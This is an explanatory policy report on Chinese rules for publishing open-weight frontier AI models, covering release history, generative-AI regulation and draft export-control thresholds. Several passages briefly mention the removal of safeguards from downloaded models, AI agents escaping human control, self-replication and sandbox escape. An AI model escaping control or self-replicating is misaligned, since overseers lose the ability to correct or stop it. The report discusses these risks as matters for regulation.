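# Conditions under which China might permit open-weight releases of frontier AI models

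## What is being asked and where Chinese releases stand

An open-weight release makes an AI model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, public so that anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter the model. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Tencent, publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Some of these are frontier models, meaning that their capability is at or near the best in the world at a given date. The state news agency Xinhua reported that when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis ranked it third in overall intelligence, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI (*China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models*, 2026).

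China has no general ban on open-weight releases of frontier AI models, although asking when it might permit them suggests that it does. In October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce proposed requiring export licences for the largest and most capable models, but promised near-automatic approval for open-source releases. In November, Moonshot and Tencent each still published the weights of a flagship model. The Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, celebrated the Moonshot release on 27 November in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).

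The question has three parts: what a release must satisfy now, what would keep releases permitted as models grow more capable, and what would lead China to permit them again after a ban. Each part needs different evidence. Present requirements can mostly be found by reading the rules. Whether permission lasts is a forecast about how officials will weigh danger against advantage for models that don't exist yet. Reopening after a ban is more speculative still, since China has never imposed one and there is no record of how it would lift it. A ban would also change the default. Officials now have to act to stop a release, but after a ban they would have to act to allow one, and someone would have to take responsibility for that decision.

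### What weights are, and what publishing them allows

A large language model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts them over vast amounts of text and other data until the model can predict that material well. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, likens the weights to billions or trillions of dials. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At the four bits per weight that Moonshot uses, that comes to about 1.4 terabytes. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reported an actual download size of 1.56 terabytes on the day the files appeared. An ordinary external disk can hold that, but running the model takes much more powerful hardware. Dell's copy of the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists a server with Nvidia B300 chips as the compatible platform.

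Nearly all the large models in this group are mixtures of experts, a design that uses only part of the parameters for each piece of text. K3 contains 896 "experts", or sub-networks, and uses 16 of them for each token (a word or fragment of a word), so about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active at a time. The total parameter count determines the size of the download and the active count determines most of the computation needed to run the model, but neither measures capability.

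Anyone who holds a model's weights can run it without the developer's knowledge, keep their data on their own machines, and train the model further for their own purposes. People's Daily cites two models built on open-weight releases. The Chinese display maker BOE built one for its factories on domestic models, and Singapore's national AI programme built one for Southeast Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen. Holders can also rent the model out to others, which helps a developer that is short of chips. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Once the weights were public, other firms could serve the customers Moonshot couldn't.

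Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's app or application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. The weights stay on servers the developer controls, so the developer can monitor use, refuse customers, fix faults or shut the model down. The leading American laboratories keep their most capable models closed.

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) describes openness as a gradient, from models that nobody outside the developer can access to models that anyone may download under various licences. One model can be available at two levels of openness. Alibaba published the weights of its flagship Qwen3.8-Max under the name Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, but the published version handles only text. Alibaba's Qwen team says on the download page that the hosted version adds vision, built-in tools and a longer default input. A model marked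 "yes" in a list of open releases may therefore lack features of the product that the company sells.

"Open source" is a stronger claim than "open weights". Strictly, it also requires releasing the training data and code, or at least enough information for outsiders to study how the developer made the model. Few developers anywhere go that far. James Landay, a Stanford computer scientist whom Krywko interviewed, warns that users of a model with an opaque history "might not know what's in there". Moonshot uses "open weight" in its own materials on K3, and Willison gives it credit for that. Chinese officials and newspapers mostly write "open source" for both, and People's Daily says that for AI models the term primarily means open weights. Under the October draft, "open-source" releases would get an easy route, but which releases that covers depends on which meaning the ministry intends.

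Licences also vary. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0. Both licences allow nearly any use, and in late 2025 Meinhardt and colleagues saw Chinese developers moving towards such permissive terms. The very largest releases of 2026 moved partly away from permissive terms. Under K3's licence, a company that sells access to the model as a service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once its group's revenue passes 20 million US dollars over any twelve months. Alibaba attached a custom commercial licence to Qwen3.8. Tencent stayed with Apache 2.0 for Hy4, which is less than a third of K3's size.

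### Why publication cannot be undone

A company that deletes a model's weights from its own page can't delete the copies other people have already made, and those copies spread quickly. Tencent put Hy4's weights on four platforms at once, two of them American-run (GitHub and Hugging Face), according to ITHome's *腾讯 Hy4 正式开源，混元 LLM 系列实现全量开放*. On the day K3's weights came out, seven providers were already selling access to it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, by Willison's count. After that, nobody knows where all the copies are. Meinhardt and colleagues write that adoption is hard to measure because people can run open models on any adequate infrastructure, so no central source has the full picture. A company trying to recall its weights would face the same problem.

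A recall would also miss models built from the released one. In September 2025, 63% of new derivative models on Hugging Face were retrained from Chinese models, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company built Kimi K3.1 Pro, its autumn flagship, by training K3 much further. Anyone with K3's weights and enough computing power could attempt something similar. A regulator who approves a release therefore approves both the model that testers examined and a starting point for other people's work. Licence terms don't help much, because they constrain only firms that fear a lawsuit and can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

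Alibaba can end access to a closed model, unlike an open-weight one, because only it holds the weights. Mynavi News' *Alibaba、次世代AI「Qwen4-Max」をプレビュー公開* (2026) reported that the company offered Qwen4-Max-Preview from 11 November 2026 and announced in advance that the service would end on the 25th.

A government therefore has to check open weights before they are published. Officials can approve a closed service provisionally and later withdraw approval, but withdrawing permission for an open model after its release affects only future releases. A ban would also leave every earlier release in circulation. It would hold outsiders at the level of the last permitted model, and its effect would depend on how fast newer models surpassed that one.

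### Flagship releases from January 2025 to December 2026

The table lists the main Chinese flagship models and whether their developers published the weights. Dates are for the first announcement unless the last column gives another. A dash means the parameter count has not been firmly confirmed.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Total parameters | Weights published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 671 billion | Yes |
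| Qwen3 (largest version) | Alibaba | April 2025 | 235 billion | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | November 2025 | 1 trillion | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | before July 2026 | 1.6 trillion | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | June 2026 | — | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | mid-July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Yes, 27 July |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | 3 August 2026 | 2.4 trillion | Yes, 13 August (text-only version) |
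| Hy4 preview | Tencent | 28 August 2026 | 770 billion | Yes |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | by September 2026 | — | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 23 October 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Yes, by 5 November |
| Hy4 | Tencent | 4 November 2026 | 770 billion | Yes, 20 November |
| Qwen4-Max Preview | Alibaba | 11 November 2026 | undisclosed at launch | No |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | 16 November 2026 | 2.4 trillion | No |

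The largest published model grew roughly fourfold in eighteen months. A trillion parameters was still remarkable in November 2025, when SiliconANGLE published *Moonshot launches open-source ‘Kimi K2 Thinking’ AI with a trillion parameters* (2025). According to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and a model from the delivery company Meituan shared the Chinese record at 1.6 trillion by the following summer, before K3 passed both.

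Since July, the bigger releases have tended to come in two steps, with paid access first and the weights some days later. The gap was about ten days for K3 and ten for Qwen3.8-Max, whose weights Alibaba had promised for the week after the announcement (Avcıoğlu, 2026, *Alibaba unveils 'largest, most capable' AI model Qwen3.8-Max*). For K3.1 Pro it was at most thirteen days, since the weights were on Hugging Face by the date of TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). For Hy4 it was sixteen, although Tencent (2026) had spoken at launch of "the coming days". The dates alone don't show whether regulation caused the Hy4 delay. By then, exporters of listed technologies had to register with the Ministry of Commerce, but K3 and Qwen3.8-Max had similar gaps before the October notice, and a business has an obvious reason to sell hosted access for a week or two before giving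 the model away.

Alibaba is hard to classify. For most of Qwen's history, it published weights for the smaller models and offered the larger "Max" line only through an API. Qwen3.8 was the first Max-scale model with published weights, as Wallstreetcn's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同* explains. Three months later, Alibaba closed the line again, selling Qwen4-Max Preview only by monthly subscription. The South Korean outlet OhmyNews noted that the company had disclosed neither the model's size nor any plan to publish it. The final version is also closed, but Alibaba's press release, quoted in TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released*, promises that smaller open-weight Qwen4 models "will soon be released".

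Qwen4-Max is probably not evidence that a ban has quietly begun. K3.1 Pro is the larger model, and Moonshot published it in the same month. The two also score almost equally on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering. According to TecAdmin, Alibaba's own launch charts put Qwen4-Max at 75.7 and K3.1 Pro at 75.5, though nobody has independently verified the scores. If officials had set a limit in November based on size or coding skill, it is hard to see how it would have blocked Qwen4-Max but not K3.1 Pro. Officials may have pressured Alibaba in particular, since it is a far bigger company and they have more leverage over it, but Alibaba's own commercial reasons would be enough to explain the pattern.

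### Who decides

Four national bodies matter most. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs technology export controls, including the export catalogue, which lists technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The Ministry of Science and Technology works with MOFCOM on the catalogue and handles the technical side of licence reviews. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and generative AI services offered to the public. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, steers industrial policy, including for AI.

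These bodies have different jobs, and the export controllers needn't share the enthusiasm that other parts of the state have shown for open models. That enthusiasm is plain enough. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing", as Krywko reports. The capital's government advertised K3 as a local achievement in Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*. The industry ministry counts more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models worldwide, a figure that People's Daily repeated six weeks after the draft controls came out. (One machine can fetch the same file many times, so this is nothing like a count of users.)

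Such praise makes it unlikely that the leadership was preparing an outright ban in late 2026, since newspapers of this rank don't usually praise something the government is about to ban. But the praise doesn't bind any ministry, and it concerns existing models. Meinhardt and colleagues say the state played a substantial part in the rise of Chinese open-weight models, but they see no guarantee that its support will continue.

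## Rules inside China that apply to a published model

A Chinese company that uploads a model's weights and does nothing else probably needs no approval under the country's generative AI rules. Those rules apply to whoever runs a model as a service for the public in mainland China, so they can apply to another company that offers the same model this way. The uploader's position is uncertain because no article in the rules mentions weights, and much depends on how one reads a definition. Export licensing is a separate system under a different ministry.

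### The 2023 Interim Measures

The main rules are in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the CAC and six other national bodies issued jointly. The Measures took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover the use of generative AI "to provide services to the public" in mainland China that generate text, images, audio or video. They exempt companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. The Measures therefore do not apply to a car maker that runs Kimi K3 only for its own engineers, or to a laboratory that trains a model and never lets outsiders use it.

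Providers covered by the Measures are responsible for the model's output as producers of online content. They must use lawful sources for their training data and for any foundation model they build on. When illegal content appears, they must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. They must also act against users who break the law, and explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors. A service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" also needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing. The Measures don't define that phrase, but a chatbot open to everyone would likely qualify.

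Uploading weights to a site such as GitHub probably doesn't count as providing a service, though this is less clear. The Measures define a provider as one that uses generative AI technology to provide a service that generates content, including through an API. A weights file generates nothing until someone runs it. A provider's duties also fit this reading, because a company that only publishes weights has no registered users to sign agreements with, can't see their prompts and can't stop a downloaded copy from generating content. Where no other law sets a penalty, the heaviest one in the Measures is an order to suspend the service, and a company that only uploads a file has no service to suspend.

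The drafting history supports the same reading. According to PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the earlier draft applied to anyone who "develops and uses" generative AI products to serve the Chinese public, directly or indirectly. The final version dropped "develops" and kept only direct provision. A company whose weights reach the public through someone else's chatbot is at most an indirect provider.

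An official could still argue that publishing a model counts as offering a service to the public. The definition of a provider includes services offered through "other means", and the definition of the technology includes models themselves. The exemption for developers wouldn't settle the argument, because it applies only if they offer no service to the public, which is the point in dispute.

### The tests for a public service

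The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654, sets out the detailed requirements for generative AI services and took effect on 1 November 2025. It is a recommended standard, so it isn't binding in itself. But it is meant to support filing, testing and evaluation, so a company that needs to file has good reason to meet it. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax, which have all published open weights, were among the organisations that drafted it.

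The checks begin with training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, the provider samples it, and if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", the provider must not collect from it. The provider samples the data again after collection, with the same limit, and then filters all of it. The standard's assessment method requires people to check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, and 96% must be clean. Automated checks cover at least a tenth of the data, and 98% of the data checked must be clean. The provider also needs records of where its data came from, and consent for personal information.

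The standard lists 31 risks in a model's output. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert state power, and nine concern discrimination. Twelve cover commercial violations and harm to other people's rights. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable content, matter for sensitive uses such as medicine and finance. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and updates it at least monthly. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of every listed risk.

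A separate test covers refusals. The provider needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and assessors draw at least 300 from each group. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. The second group includes questions about China's political system, history and heroes, so a model can't pass by refusing every question about China.

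The output test measures what the model produces before any outside filtering. A developer therefore has to train acceptable behaviour into the weights, and if it publishes the version that passed, the published model will behave the same way, at least until someone retrains it. But none of the 31 risks is specifically about help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or about a model escaping human control. An assessor could fit some of these under "endangering national security", but a model could meet every numerical target without anyone having measured how well it breaks into computers.

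The standard includes rules for models that run on a user's own device. The provider of such a service must activate it through official channels, review its output, keep safety logs and push updates when the device goes online. These measures work for software that stays in contact with its provider, but someone who downloads only the weights gets none of them. The standard has no separate clause for that case.

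### One model in two companies' hands

Suppose a startup in Hangzhou trains a model, uploads the weights under a permissive licence and offers no app, API or demonstration page. On the reading above, it isn't a provider, so it needs no security assessment or filing under the Measures, and no question bank. The exemption lifts only the duties in the Measures, so other laws still govern how the startup used personal data and copyrighted text in training.

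If a second company downloads the file and opens a chatbot for the Chinese public, it becomes the provider. Suppose assessors ask the model 1,000 questions and 930 of the answers are acceptable, which is a pass. They then ask 300 questions that it should refuse, and it refuses 280 (93.3%), five short of the 285 required. The company has to train its copy further and test it again, but the startup's file stays online unchanged.

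The training-data checks are harder to carry out, because the standard assigns them to the service provider. Here that is the chatbot company, which didn't train the model and may never have seen the data. It would need records from the startup, and a permissive licence doesn't oblige the startup to supply them.

Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* explains that the February 2024 technical document behind the 2025 standard barred companies from using unregistered third-party foundation models in public services. Even a developer that only published weights therefore had a reason to register its model, since other firms in China couldn't otherwise build public services on it. The 2025 standard has no such ban. Providers should disclose which foundation model they use, but the assessment treats this as optional. The Measures still require foundation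 models to come from a "lawful" source, but don't explain what makes a source lawful.

Few startups only upload weights. One that adds a chat page or a paid API for the public in China becomes a provider too. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent all run public services in China, so they have to deal with the content regulator whether or not they release their weights. That gives officials informal leverage over a release even where the Measures give them no formal authority.

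### Safety frameworks without legal force

China's standards experts have addressed open models more directly than its binding rules have. National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which administers the security standard, released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. Lin (2025) describes it in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* as a government draft written with research organisations and leading companies. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that it shows growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. They reasonably treat it as evidence of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers see the risks. The framework does not require developers to seek approval for a release.

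A year later, TC260 published a third version, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The committee identifies two weaknesses of open-source models: people can remove, weaken or bypass their safety mechanisms, and nobody can update or repair every copy. In the same paragraph, it criticises closed models because the vendor alone designs their safeguards and outsiders struggle to audit them. So the committee treats openness as one source of risk among several, and still ranks promoting AI innovation as the first priority.

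The framework isn't compulsory, but regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise a company, according to Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, in an interview carried in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). His interviewer noted that version 3.0 also lists prohibited acts in downloading and using open-source models. Those concern the people who download and use a model more than the company that publishes it. A publisher would still be unwise to ignore the framework, since TC260 wrote it under the guidance of the CAC, which also oversees the publisher's chatbot.

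### Laws and standards in preparation

Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 added its first article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting research on algorithms, building up training data and computing power, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It imposes no specific duty on a model's developer and doesn't mention open source. The amendments also raised some fines, which matters more to chatbot operators because the Interim Measures refer to the Cybersecurity Law for penalties.

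Legal scholars have gone further. The second version of a model AI law (2024), drafted by a group led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposes to reduce or waive liability for people who provide AI free and open source, if they can show that their compliance system meets national standards. The proposal has no official force, but it shows one way to attach safety conditions to open release.

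On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, announced that China would speed up AI legislation and establish safety standards and ethical norms covering AI's whole life cycle, according to 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). He promised transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials with room for error. He also said that developers and operators should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities.

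The phrase "whole life cycle" matters for open weights because a life cycle starts with development, the stage that the Interim Measures left out when their drafters dropped "develops". A law covering the whole life cycle could require tests before any release, open or closed. This is only a possibility so far, since Wang's reported remarks contain no threshold and no specific rule for weights. He also said that China would keep encouraging "open development" of AI during the current five-year plan, which runs to 2030, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*. That is mildly reassuring, although the Chinese phrase is broader than open source and can also mean openness to foreign cooperation.

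A binding standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision, could matter more. China has begun drafting one, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a September 2026 report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. A May 2026 policy already requires developers to get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour. A company can do this for agents on its own servers. It can train a published model to accept interruption, but it can't interrupt a copy on somebody else's machine. Open models could therefore pass a standard that tests how they behave before release, but not one that requires the developer to keep control afterwards, however well behaved they were.

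China Policy's *institutionalising open source* describes a wider move to govern the open-source ecosystem by bringing it onshore and standardising it. It notes a tension in this, since open source works because it is distributed, international and lightly governed.

### Use abroad and after modification

The Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. Singapore's national AI programme needs no Chinese filing when it builds a model on Qwen for its own region, and the Measures do not require Alibaba to test that model. The one article on foreign services covers those provided to China from abroad, and lets the CAC have noncompliant ones blocked. Even a Chinese company that runs a chatbot solely for overseas customers seems to fall outside the wording of the Measures.

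There is a similar gap for modified models. Under the security standard, a provider must have a process for reassessing its model after an important update. Someone who downloads the weights and trains out the refusals has this duty only if they open a public service in China, and in that case the duty falls on them, not the original developer. Neither the Measures nor the security standard requires the publisher to test before release how easily others can remove the safeguards.

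Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* says that Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, though not to the public. These reports can miss incidents involving published models, because a developer may never learn what someone else's copy has done. Colville also reports that Z.ai removed a public list of software vulnerabilities that its GLM-5.3 model had found, and now says it will publish future findings through state databases. Officials may therefore learn more about what an open model can do than its foreign users can.

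Few Chinese developers publish safety results voluntarily. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety test results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a report on the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Companies may have run tests that they kept private, so the figure measures disclosure more than testing.

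China's domestic rules do little to address officials' concerns about how foreign users might use a frontier model. They let the state regulate chatbots in China in some detail, but they don't clearly authorize it to inspect a model's weights before the developer uploads them. The Ministry of Commerce's October proposal would create that authority through export law.

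## The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48, which would give officials legal authority over a model's weights before anyone uploads them. One part proposes adding 40 technologies to the export catalogue and was open for comment until 15 November. The other took effect at once and requires companies to register exports of those technologies until the revised catalogue comes into force.

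MOFCOM promises an automatic export licence for open-source releases of China's largest or strongest models, but not for the technologies it wants to prohibit, which include some forms of AI-driven hacking. The draft's strictest limit on open releases therefore has little to do with a model's size.

### From the July meetings to the October draft

Developers had months of warning. Reuters reported on 7 July 2026, two weeks before the Financial Times did, that MOFCOM had led meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their best models. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, examined the Reuters story in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*. Reuters relied on three unnamed people, two of whom described talk of limits on both closed models and "more open versions". The limits might apply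 only to future models, and it wasn't clear that there would be any. Webster thought such meetings would make sense as a first step towards intervention, but called the report "not at all conclusive".

A later post by Yuyuantantian, a social media account of the state broadcaster CCTV, fits this. It said on 22 October that departments had begun preparing the revision in the first half of the year and had consulted research institutes, industry bodies and leading companies. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026), the post quoted two lawyers at the Beijing firm Dacheng, who compared the text with a first draft from a few months earlier. They said that officials had kept adjusting the criteria in some AI entries and had accepted several of the companies' requests.

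The controls MOFCOM proposed in October were milder than the July report had suggested they might be. The ministry did not restrict foreign access to hosted models, and it offered an easy route for open source. The companies may have won those concessions, or officials may never have intended anything tougher, but it is hard to tell without the first draft.

MOFCOM gave its reasons in published answers, which ITHome (2026) reprinted in full. The ministry says it wants to keep AI "safe and controllable" while encouraging open source and cooperation. Its example of a risk is software that writes and mutates malicious code, which non-state groups could use against infrastructure, defence or government systems. It calls the revision routine and says the change targets no country. Officials have revised the catalogue several times since 2001, though not always for routine reasons. Beijing added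 algorithms in 2020 after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its American business was sold, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026).

Protecting Chinese know-how may be another motive. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter whose writers spent three days on the draft, classes the frontier-model controls as mainly about intellectual property and the cyber controls as mainly about state security. That seems somewhat inconsistent with an easy route for open source, since publishing weights gives away much of the intellectual property. The motive matters because a developer could try to satisfy officials who fear misuse by showing that its model is safe, but no safety test would help if officials wanted to stop foreigners from copying technology in which China leads.

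### What applies already

Since 16 October, anyone exporting a listed technology has had to register first on MOFCOM's online platform. etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) gives the four situations that trigger the duty:

- transferring ownership of the technology to someone abroad;
- authorising its use abroad;
- passing ownership or actual control of technology in China to a foreign party;
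- anything else that MOFCOM later specifies.

The duty to register also covers exports that had begun but not finished by that date, and companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) notes that registration is a filing, so companies don't have to wait for approval, but it doesn't replace any authorisation that other rules require.

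None of the four triggers mentions open source. One of them is authorising use abroad, and uploading a model under an open licence looks like an example, since the licence allows people abroad to use the technology. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal lists the licensing of model weights as an example of this trigger in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). ChinaTalk noticed that the registration form has a space for exports made without a contract, which may be meant for open-source releases. But the form also has fields for the recipient, the destination and the expected value of the export, which suit open-source releases badly. A company that puts a file on a public website can't know who will download it or where, and charges nothing.

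ChinaTalk found no earlier catalogue revision that came with interim registration. It believes Beijing is gathering data to decide what to license. If so, the filings of late 2026 could influence the final thresholds.

The licensing rules don't seem to have taken effect by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still calls the text a consultation draft. Parts of the article seem to have been written before comments closed, so it is good evidence, but not proof, that no final catalogue had appeared.

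### Separate tests for data and capability

AI accounts for 23 of the 40 proposed additions. By Jincheng Tongda & Neal's count, MOFCOM would prohibit the export of six and restrict the other 17. The entries on large models use criteria based on a model's training data and, separately, its size or capability.

The draft controls would prohibit the export of models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law, and then used to provide services. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, describes this class as data whose leak could pose a particularly serious threat to political security, the economy, social order or the public interest. Ordinary web text wouldn't qualify, so this entry probably matters most for models built with state or industrial records.

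Models trained on "important data", a lower class, would need a licence unless that data is lawfully available to the public or makes up at most 0.1% of the training data. The 0.1% exclusion would apply only if the data has not substantially improved the model's ability to help develop core technologies in the field concerned, the developer has taken the necessary security measures, and the model does not reproduce the data in its output.

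Training sets are so large that 0.1% of one can be a lot of data. People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) reports that Alibaba trained the Qwen models behind Singapore's regional model on 36 trillion tokens. If officials count in tokens, 0.1% of that is 36 billion, enough for a large archive of sensitive documents. The further conditions would then mostly determine which models are restricted.

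The entry that matters most for open releases covers "core technology". That includes a large model's weights and key checkpoints (saved intermediate versions), its source code and architecture, and techniques for training it or running it faster. Exporting any of these would require a licence if the model met any one of three tests:

- training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual unit of training compute);
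- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- the model ranks in the global top 10 at the time of export.

Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat the draft's data and capability entries as separate, and they warn that escaping the important-data entry doesn't exempt a model from the others. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters would therefore need a licence whatever its training data, and a small model trained on important data could need one too. Some press reports have merged the two entries. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the draft as covering models trained on important data "and containing at least 2 trillion parameters" or ranking in the top 10. On that reading, a developer that used no important data could publish a model of any size without a licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026),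 a law firm's summary, puts both entries in one bullet point, which makes them easy to confuse.

The ranking test is much vaguer than the numerical ones. According to ChinaTalk, MOFCOM refers to public evaluations by "mainstream" testing organisations and large industrial platforms in China or abroad. The rankings can measure overall performance, a specialised ability, global usage, safety, training efficiency or something else. There is no list of approved rankings, and rankings often disagree, so a model might be twelfth overall and still qualify because it came eighth in a narrow category.

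Usage rankings could also catch models that nobody would call frontier. The fast, cheap DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was the most-used model on the marketplace OpenRouter when Colville wrote in October. He points out that both Xinhua and People's Daily use OpenRouter's figures to show how popular Chinese models are abroad, so officials might well accept its ranking. If companies can rent a model for a week or two before its weights are published, as is the habit, it may already have a high usage rank on the day of release, when an unused model would have none.

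### Why the parameter test bites first

No Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 had reached the draft's compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI that ChinaTalk cites. The largest Chinese training runs used roughly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. The threshold looks like the most important test partly because American rules use the same figure. ChinaTalk notes that it appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and is the threshold in California's SB 53.

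A simple formula shows why. Training compute is roughly

compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

For each token, the computer does about two operations per active parameter to run the model forwards and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Training a model with 100 billion active parameters, close to Kimi K3's 104 billion, takes about 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per token. Its developer would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, more than four times the 36 trillion in the Qwen example. With 36 trillion tokens, a model would need about 460 billion active parameters to reach the threshold. If Moonshot had trained K3 on that many tokens, an assumption made here for illustration, the total would be about 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, close to Epoch's figure for the largest Chinese runs.

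The two thresholds would be much closer together for a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. A dense model with 2 trillion parameters would reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP after only 8.3 trillion tokens. Chinese developers are short of chips, and a mixture of experts lets them build a very large model without using all of it for every token. As a result, their models reach the parameter limit long before the compute limit. The formula leaves some things out, such as the compute used to generate practice attempts when developers train a model by trial and error, but that would have to grow enormously to close a fivefold gap.

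In October, ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen3.8. DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai had models near or above 1 trillion, and ChinaTalk expects their next releases could exceed 2 trillion. Alibaba announced plans in September for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters. If the threshold does not change, most Chinese flagships will probably need a licence within a generation or two.

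MOFCOM could raise the threshold. It promises in its published answers to adjust the catalogue as technology develops and to remove technologies that are no longer advanced. The ranking test adjusts automatically, because a model leaves the top 10 when ten better ones appear, but the two numerical limits stay the same until officials change them. ChinaTalk notes that parameter count is a design choice, so a company that wanted to avoid the paperwork could build a model with 1.9 trillion parameters and train it for longer, and that model might still rank in the top 10.

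### Attack code, vulnerabilities and agents

A developer could pass all the size and ranking tests and still be restricted by the cyber entries. MOFCOM wants to prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code, adapt it to a target's defences and keep changing it to avoid detection. According to Akin's summary, the prohibition would apply if the technology meets set performance thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Colville also lists self-replication and escaping from a sandbox (an isolated test environment) among the abilities involved.

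The draft controls would restrict AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities only above certain benchmarks. In Jincheng Tongda & Neal's reading, the draft requires a licence instead of imposing a ban because defenders need the same capability to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do. A model that helps defenders can often help attackers too, since finding a flaw is much of the work of exploiting it.

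The draft would also require a licence for AI agent technology above set thresholds, covering planning tasks, coordinating several agents, using tools and making decisions in competitive situations. An agent that meets those thresholds would be prohibited technology if its developer intended it specifically or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. A general-purpose agent wouldn't be banned just because an army could use it.

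It is less clear whether the ban on attack code could cover a general-purpose model. The entry would affect few open releases if it covers only products designed for hacking, but if it covers any model that passes the performance thresholds, a strong enough coding model could become prohibited technology even if its developer never intended it for attacks. Akin's summary describes technology "capable of" attacking sensitive systems, which suggests the broader reading. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies to consider both what a technology can do and what its makers designed it for.

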